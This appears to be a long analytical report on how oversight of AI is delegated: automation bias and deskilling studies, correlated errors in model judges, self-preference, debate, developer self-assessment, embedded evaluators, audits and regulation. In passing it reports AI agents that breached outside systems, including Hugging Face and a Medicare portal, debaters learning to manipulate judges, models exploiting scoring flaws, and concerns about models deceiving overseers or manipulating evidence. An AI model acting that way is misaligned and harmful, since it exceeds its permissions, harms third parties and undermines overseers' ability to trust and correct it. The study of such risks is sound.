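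How much people have at stake may explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks that meant little to them, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four without it all used experts doing work like their own. Three of the nine did too, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. The mammogram experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because the radiologists were doing their own kind of work and the effect was large.

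People also defer to advice that they believe comes from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced participants' accuracy under either label. An institution that replaced its AI adviser with a human one would therefore still have some of this problem.

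An AI system could withhold its advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this helped clinicians on balance but led them to miss more conditions (false negatives). Perhaps some of them took the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Losing the skill to check

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from bowel examinations in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI detection system, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. According to the summary in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the rate in examinations without AI fell to 22.4% after several months of routine AI use, a drop of about a fifth.

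The study was observational. It compared different patients at different times, and it had no comparison clinic that never used the AI system. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors were also still using AI on other patients, so they may have got used to waiting for a prompt, and that habit could disappear if the prompts stopped for good.

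*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, tested this last possibility. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is a less exact measure than counting those that found an adenoma.

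| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The drop in Poland corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below that interval, so the Norwegian result is fairly good evidence against a lasting loss of that size.

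However, AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, and they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found the AI's sound signal disturbing. AI did help the inexperienced doctors, but they had about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

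Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI might even improve later performance without it. However, they reviewed past records from only six doctors.

The doctors in all three studies kept examining patients themselves, with or without a machine's help. The argument about AI judgment concerns staff who stop doing the work for years or never learn it. These studies do not test that, but giving up a task altogether probably does at least as much damage as doing it with help.

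### How one model scores another

A developer can rarely pay people to read thousands of AI answers, so it often uses a language model as the judge. Given a question, the judge marks an answer right or wrong, gives it a score, or picks the better of two answers. Developers use the results to rank and train models, so a judge's mistakes can carry over into the next model's behaviour.

If a judge has no answer key, it will tend to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters. They needed a measure of similarity that ignores agreement on right answers, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree at least 81% of the time even if they have nothing in common. Their measure is

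κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.42. A κ of zero means they agree no more than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.

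Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Some of those higher marks were deserved, because good judges resemble good models, but the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

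They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They admit that they have shown only correlations, and that multiple-choice questions are not how most people use these systems.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure, which was how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, 71 models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. On another set, 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Matches were more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

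Random guessing is an easy standard to exceed, because some wrong options tempt both people and machines more than others. Still, when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, weaker models scored higher than they deserved, especially if they came from the same company as the judge. Models better than the judge scored lower than they deserved, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

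Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, around 20% got none. Some of them may have been the weakest applicants, since the firms were all filling the same job. But if one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the others are more likely to do the same than if the models' errors were independent.

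### What a second checker adds

Recent models still often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers. Each picked the better answer more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing judges from different companies made almost no difference. This held after adjusting for how hard each pair was, though difficulty was measured only by the errors of weaker models.

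Suppose an AI system's output contains 1,000 errors, and the first checker misses 100 of them. A second checker also misses 10% of errors. If its misses are independent of the first checker's, it catches 90 of the remaining 100. If their misses are correlated, the share of errors that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are their separate miss rates and r is the correlation. With r at 0.56, both miss 6% of all the errors, so the second checker catches only 40 of the remaining 100.

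| Second checker | Misses on its own | r | Catches of the remaining 100 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Similar strong model | 10% | 0.56 | 40 | 60 |
| Weaker, dissimilar model | 34% | 0.07 | 56 | 44 |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 10% | 1 | 0 | 100 |

The figures for the weaker model also come from Hossain and colleagues, who found that small open models were wrong about a third of the time but shared few errors with the leading ones. The weaker model is a better second checker than the stronger one because it misses different things. It would also raise many more false alarms for someone to deal with. The example assumes that judges miss errors in the same pattern as they misjudge pairs of answers, an assumption Hossain and colleagues did not test.

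How the institution combines the verdicts matters too. In the example, one objection is enough to flag an error, but Hossain and colleagues used a majority vote. A group that mixed strong and weak judges got 91.5% of pairs right, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models by themselves. The weak judges' different opinions contained useful information, but the vote gave them too much weight.

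Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and the best single model did as well as the whole panel. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

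Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as the panel's errors may be reasonable readings. But the panel did no better on a different task, which was to compare pairs of answers. By the same measure, human annotators' votes were worth between four and six.

Running one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one small model judged 46.3% of cases correctly by itself and 48.2% when five runs voted. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends running the checker twice on known mistakes before paying for more checks. If the two runs nearly always miss the same ones, the gains from more runs will level off, and the money is better spent on a different kind of model, an outside source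 or a tool.

### Whether models favour their own answers

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own text higher than other models' text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises their finding that models better at recognising their own writing preferred it more strongly. This bias would matter most when a developer uses one of its models to assess the next one.

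Later work found a much smaller effect. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model that got a question wrong is often a bad judge of answers to that question, whoever wrote them. They replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and repeated the comparison. On one test, a small Qwen model favoured its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' inferior answers. About half of the earlier results they re-examined stayed statistically significant, and for a larger Qwen model the difference was 11.9 points.

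In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Each judge may have favoured the answer because it was its own, or because the same views shaped both the answer and the ranking. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%, rather than increasing it, which fits the second explanation better.

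But authorship seems to matter in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference when the experiment removed stylistic clues and adjusted for answer quality and each judge's strictness. Adding a label that marked an answer as the judge's own or another model's then shifted the judge's scores. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own work even with a detailed marking scheme. The bias was stronger where they recognised the work as their own, especially on coding tasks.

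For an institution, fixing a judge's leniency matters more than explaining it. Hiding who wrote an answer can help only against favouritism, while using a judge that really differs from the answer's author can also help against shared opinions.

### When AI help improves checking

Checking by another model often works. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem. One model proposed solutions until a checking model accepted one, and the researchers measured how much more often the accepted solutions were right than the first model's ordinary answers. The gain was largest when the two models came from different families and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. Mathematical and logical problems benefited most, presumably because their solutions are easier to check than to find.

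As models improved, they became better at checking other families' work but not their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models already check themselves as they work, so another round of checking finds little. Their result is more encouraging than that of Hossain and colleagues, who found that judges from different companies shared as many errors as judges from the same company. The two teams used different tasks, and Hossain and colleagues tested newer and stronger models, so the benefit of using a checker from a different family may be shrinking.

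A weaker supervisor can also improve a stronger model. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, small, specially trained supervisor models were right 79.2% of the time on average. Larger models started at 75.1% and reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' answers. They improved more when their mistakes differed from their supervisors' mistakes. However, the larger models were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for systems far more capable than their supervisors.

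Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the systems being judged. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested it with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 60% without help, while weaker models acting as judges were 76% accurate with debate and 48% without.

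Those judges lacked only the text, which the debaters could quote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that when judges have the same information as the debaters but less ability, debate does not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone. In the paper's own experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when people instead questioned one AI adviser that argued for a single answer, right or wrong.

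This is an improvement, but each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to rule out that true accuracy after the debate was no better than chance. Combining several judges' weighted votes did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop may be due to chance. Both models started well above the human judges and had less to learn. Carro and colleagues also describe recent attempts to train models through debate. In one, training made the models less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring. In another, the debaters learned to manipulate the judge.

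A person working with an AI does not always outperform the better of the two working alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult diagnoses. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access could have scored higher by trusting the model more, but they had no sure way to tell when it was right.

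*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. So the physicians who gain most from AI suggestions may be the least able to spot bad ones. Training might change this, since *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that the benefits are larger when physicians first learn how to use AI.

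A better arrangement gives each checker the cases it handles best. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI system checked whether statements were factual and left the ones it was unsure of to people. The combined ratings were more accurate than either the people's or the AI's alone. The people did better still with an AI assistant that found evidence for them. But when the assistant also showed its verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong.

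This arrangement depends on the system being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The system doesn't pass its confident mistakes on to people, so an institution would still need to check a random sample of the cases that the system handled alone.

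## How AI companies and public institutions delegate oversight today

The company that built a new AI model usually judges for itself whether the model is safe to release. Nobody has a known correct answer to check that judgement against, unlike in experiments where researchers plant bad advice and know what a good checker should notice.

### How developers judge their own models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its Claude models. Under the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually also asks outsiders it trusts to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate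 and what the company may develop or release.

They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after they have decided. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already create.

The same company therefore sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides how to respond to the results. Boeing's ODA unit at least made its findings for the FAA, which wrote the rules and issued the certificate.

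As internal safeguards, Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and lets any employee anonymously report a breach of the policy. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from publicly raising safety concerns. Under this policy, Anthropic's staff have no regulator to tell, but they are freer to tell the public than Boeing's representatives, who had no general duty to tell the FAA what they knew.

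Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives an example of such a judgement. Anthropic had already assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new alignment properties that concerned the company.

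Comparing each model with the last one saves effort, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. NASA's engineers reasoned similarly when they used earlier flights to judge damaged seals. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives experience with previous models as only one of four grounds for arguing that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The others concern how the current models were trained, experiments in which the company deliberately used adversarial training, and a new assessment of the models' behavior.

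OpenAI also applies its own framework. On 1 September 2026 it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, while limiting access to the most powerful cyber functions. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, judged that the model met it, and decided which restrictions would make a release acceptable.

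The finding was inconvenient for OpenAI, which had paused some internal work on Astra in August while it strengthened its controls. Self-assessment is therefore not always lenient. But a company that declares its model dangerously capable also advertises how capable it is, whereas Boeing had nothing to gain from a worse hazard rating for MCAS. It was harder to judge whether the restrictions were strong enough, and the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own assessment of that.

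### Who can move the threshold

An AI developer can judge whether it has met its own standard and can also change that standard. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Under the February version, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

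The person who led the rewrite defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, partly because some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. This concern is reasonable because a threshold set years ahead may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and staff would then spend time on a test that no longer matters.

Later revisions tightened some oversight provisions and loosened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In May, it changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, points out that the old threshold covered a model that could significantly help people make such weapons, while the new one covers only a model that can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. He considers the new threshold strictly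 harder to cross. He also notes that Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

Two weeks after the change, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the new threshold. It might well have crossed the old one. Anthropic may have been right that the old wording was too broad, and it kept safeguards on the version it released to the public. But a regulator that wanted to change a safety standard shortly before an aircraft had to meet it would normally have to explain the change to people outside the agency first.

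Anthropic publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and records the differences, so outsiders can measure how much it has changed. Nobody could do that with the FAA's gradual delegation to Boeing while it was happening. Publishing the changes doesn't constrain Anthropic much, because flexibility is the policy's fundamental design principle, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

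The company also grades its progress towards its own safety goals. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. The participants are a good benchmark because their findings don't depend on Anthropic's skill or effort. But Anthropic set the goal, built the system and made the comparison.

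### Outsiders at a company desk

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Otherwise, it requires a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It also selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on work for AI companies.

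In October 2026 Anthropic went well beyond this minimum by giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

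In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. That would put METR in nearly the opposite position to the FAA, which could refuse to certify the MAX but didn't understand MCAS. METR may come to understand Anthropic's models very well, but it has no power to stop a release. It can only inform the public or influence those who have that power.

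Other evaluators get less information and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is planning a middle tier of evaluators who would receive more information and could publish without approval.

According to METR's *Featured Research*, the nonprofit accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units used to meter model use. Refusing payment removes the fee that gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to be lenient. But the company still chooses its evaluator and, because the arrangement is voluntary, can presumably end it. An organisation that exists to examine unreleased models would have little to publish if developers withdrew access.

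Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access may be similar, but a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. That could help the team learn of hazards that nobody has written down. But Kwak thinks bank regulators came to see things as bankers did through this kind of contact, although there is no evidence so far that it has affected METR's judgement.

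OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice.

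Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak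 to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

The limit on conversations matters because engineers who are worried about a model may not want the company to know they talked to Apollo. Under these terms, Apollo would probably hear less from them.

Access is also limited to models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). A company that helps decide the scope of an inspection can steer it away from a problem without hiding anything, much as Boeing's description of MCAS did. The four agreements differ in this respect. In one of its two assessments, METR can choose what to investigate and how to test the model, while Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's project comes closest to examining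 who has real authority over a release, because it plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether a model is ready.

Both companies also link their work with evaluators to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme supports its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessment of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

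### What laws could change

Laws could take some of these choices away from the companies. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. But Gujarat's factories also had a legal duty to submit annual audits, and those audits achieved little until researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

Two California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, an idea close to Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. A government that keeps a list of auditors can remove a bad one, but developers may still be able to pick the most lenient auditor on the list, as car owners could with New York's licensed garages.

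The European Commission has gone furthest. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission chooses who evaluates the model, and the developer can't dismiss them. But the Act leaves routine evaluation of the most powerful models to the companies that make them, so the Commission still has the same difficulty the FAA had in working out when a closer look is necessary.

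Some AI developers want more legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposes laws on risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and the speed at which companies use AI to build better AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), the proposal would let the government block a model that it deemed unsafe after independent testing. Outside checks would then be backed by a power to refuse, which they now lack. Stigler would point out that an established company may gain from rules that burden its smaller competitors, but that is no reason to think the rules would be bad for the public.

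Even Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". thezvi, who quotes this line in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposals but doubts that audits would have any real force. He thinks a company could easily satisfy a legal duty to write a risk report while ignoring its purpose. Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and another for its own use. It explains that the law defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds that its own policy doesn't adopt. That explanation and thezvi's concern can both be valid, and an auditor would need to know which of the two documents guides decisions.

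### The case for the developer's knowledge

A good argument for letting developers do much of the checking themselves is that they know their systems best. They hold the training data, the records of each training run and the intermediate versions of the model, and they employ the people who decided how to build it. An outsider who arrives for a few weeks has to learn all this first.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept much of this argument. They agree that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, and that it takes an expert to interpret them. So they think publishing more information cannot by itself justify trust in the most advanced AI companies, and they conclude that expert auditors should see the confidential material and report on it.

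Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first of four levels, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The proposal recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and acknowledges that the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

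No audit today could therefore rule out the kind of deception Boeing's technical pilots used on the FAA. An honest audit at the first level would have had the same weakness as the MAX's certification, because it would have assessed the system as the company described it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and to observe a waiting period before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. This body would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat if it repeated some of the auditors' work, but it would do much less if it only read their reports.

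They also recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. The FAA had no such rule in 2016, when Boeing strengthened MCAS and the old hazard rating stayed in place.

Several people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted it. Their argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but a developer could fairly say that both sides have an interest in the outcome.

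The developer's superior knowledge also gives it real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model. This knowledge is a reason to involve the developer's engineers in every assessment. It would justify leaving the decision to the developer only if the company's interests closely matched the public's, and a company facing strong competition can't easily promise that.

### How outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents

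Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, publicly disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked earlier that month. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were the likely source.

The Australian government had to wait longer. In June one of OpenAI's systems intruded into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, at least ten days later and more than two months after the intrusion.

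Anthropic had similar delays. Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April.

These dates show that the developers could lose track of their own systems for weeks, which limits the argument that developers know their systems best. They also show how much depended on the companies' willingness to report. Someone at Hugging Face could notice an attack on Hugging Face, but a failure that stays inside a developer's own network has no outside victim to report it. The dates don't establish that anyone concealed anything, because a company needs time to work out what its systems did, and a false alarm would also do harm.

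California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI may dispute that description or the number. If the allegation is roughly right, the publicly known incidents are a poor guide to how often such failures occur.

Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each took one minute to read, three people working 40-hour weeks would need almost ten weeks to read them all.

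The investigators therefore "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. The people checking AI agents thus depended on other AI agents to do it. They sensibly said so openly and treated the results with suspicion, but six days left them little time to verify much of the work.

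### AI systems that check AI companies

Developers plan to use AI systems routinely to check work. Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical work on its models and to have AI systems search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or other AI systems. No human team could read that much, so the realistic alternative is for people to read a small sample. But if the AI searching the logs and the AI being checked are both Claude models, they may share blind spots.

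Claude also contributes to the risk assessments, and the August Risk Report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review can help only if people treat Claude's objections as a reason to look again. Claude's approval is worth less than an objection, because Claude probably learned many of its ideas about AI risk from the same sources as the people who wrote the report, and some from those people themselves.

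Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", also relies on AI judgment. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. The index is separate from the policy's threshold for automated research, though both concern the automation of AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI probably helped to double the pace of progress. Crossing it is one of the two conditions that make an outside review compulsory even if the trust doesn't request one.

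A model that favoured its own work would presumably exaggerate how much it led, which would bring outside review closer. The index could therefore be wrong in a way that goes against the company's interests. There is no independent rating of the same work. METR's staff might now be able to re-rate a random sample, which would take far less time than rating everything.

Anthropic expects the problem to grow. In its policy, it warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and may also be good at deception. It recommends that developers then take seriously the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

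### Code review at twice the volume

The best measurements of what happens when AI produces more work than people can check come from software. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. If the change later causes trouble, someone can revert it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers whose pull requests rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. The share that reviewers merged stayed flat, as did the share later reverted.

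The obvious reading is that quality held up. AI tools may have helped people write twice as many changes of the same standard and helped reviewers keep pace. Many companies would be delighted with this result.

The same figures could also come from less thorough review. If reviewers spent no more time in total, each change received less than half as much attention as before. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, so the revert rate depends on how many faults get through review and how many of those faults people later notice.

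Suppose a team used to merge 100 changes, four of which had a serious fault, and it found and reverted two of those four. It now merges 209 changes, 15 of which have a serious fault, but it has time to find and revert only four. The revert rate is about 2% in both periods, but the number of serious faults left in the code has risen from two to 11.

The merge rate has a similar weakness. Overwhelmed reviewers may approve changes they would once have rejected, so the rate could hold steady even as the quality of the changes they receive falls. These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't show that this happened. A company could check by asking experienced engineers to review a random sample of merged changes again without hurrying, or by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. Either check would cost less than Gujarat's back-checks, which required factory visits.

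### Public agencies that use AI

Regulators have begun to use AI, though the public knows more about the tools than about how carefully staff check their output. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa to its staff, including the scientists who review medicines and medical devices. It can summarise reports of side effects and compare product labels. The following month CNN reported complaints from employees that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist. The agency's leaders said using it was optional.

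A reviewer can quickly catch a made-up citation by looking it up, but a summary that leaves out an important side effect is much harder to catch, because the reviewer would have to read the original reports that the summary was meant to replace. The same kind of omission kept MCAS out of the FAA's view. The FDA's claims about the time Elsa saves don't show whether reviewers still read enough of the original reports to notice such omissions.

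ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished FAA rule. The department's general counsel told staff he wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect. Employees warned that the work takes expertise and that mistakes could endanger people.

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect, so outsiders would get a chance to find errors. Companies have a strong reason to object to a requirement that costs them money, but less reason to point out a hazard the draft omits. The travellers the rule is meant to protect may never read the draft.

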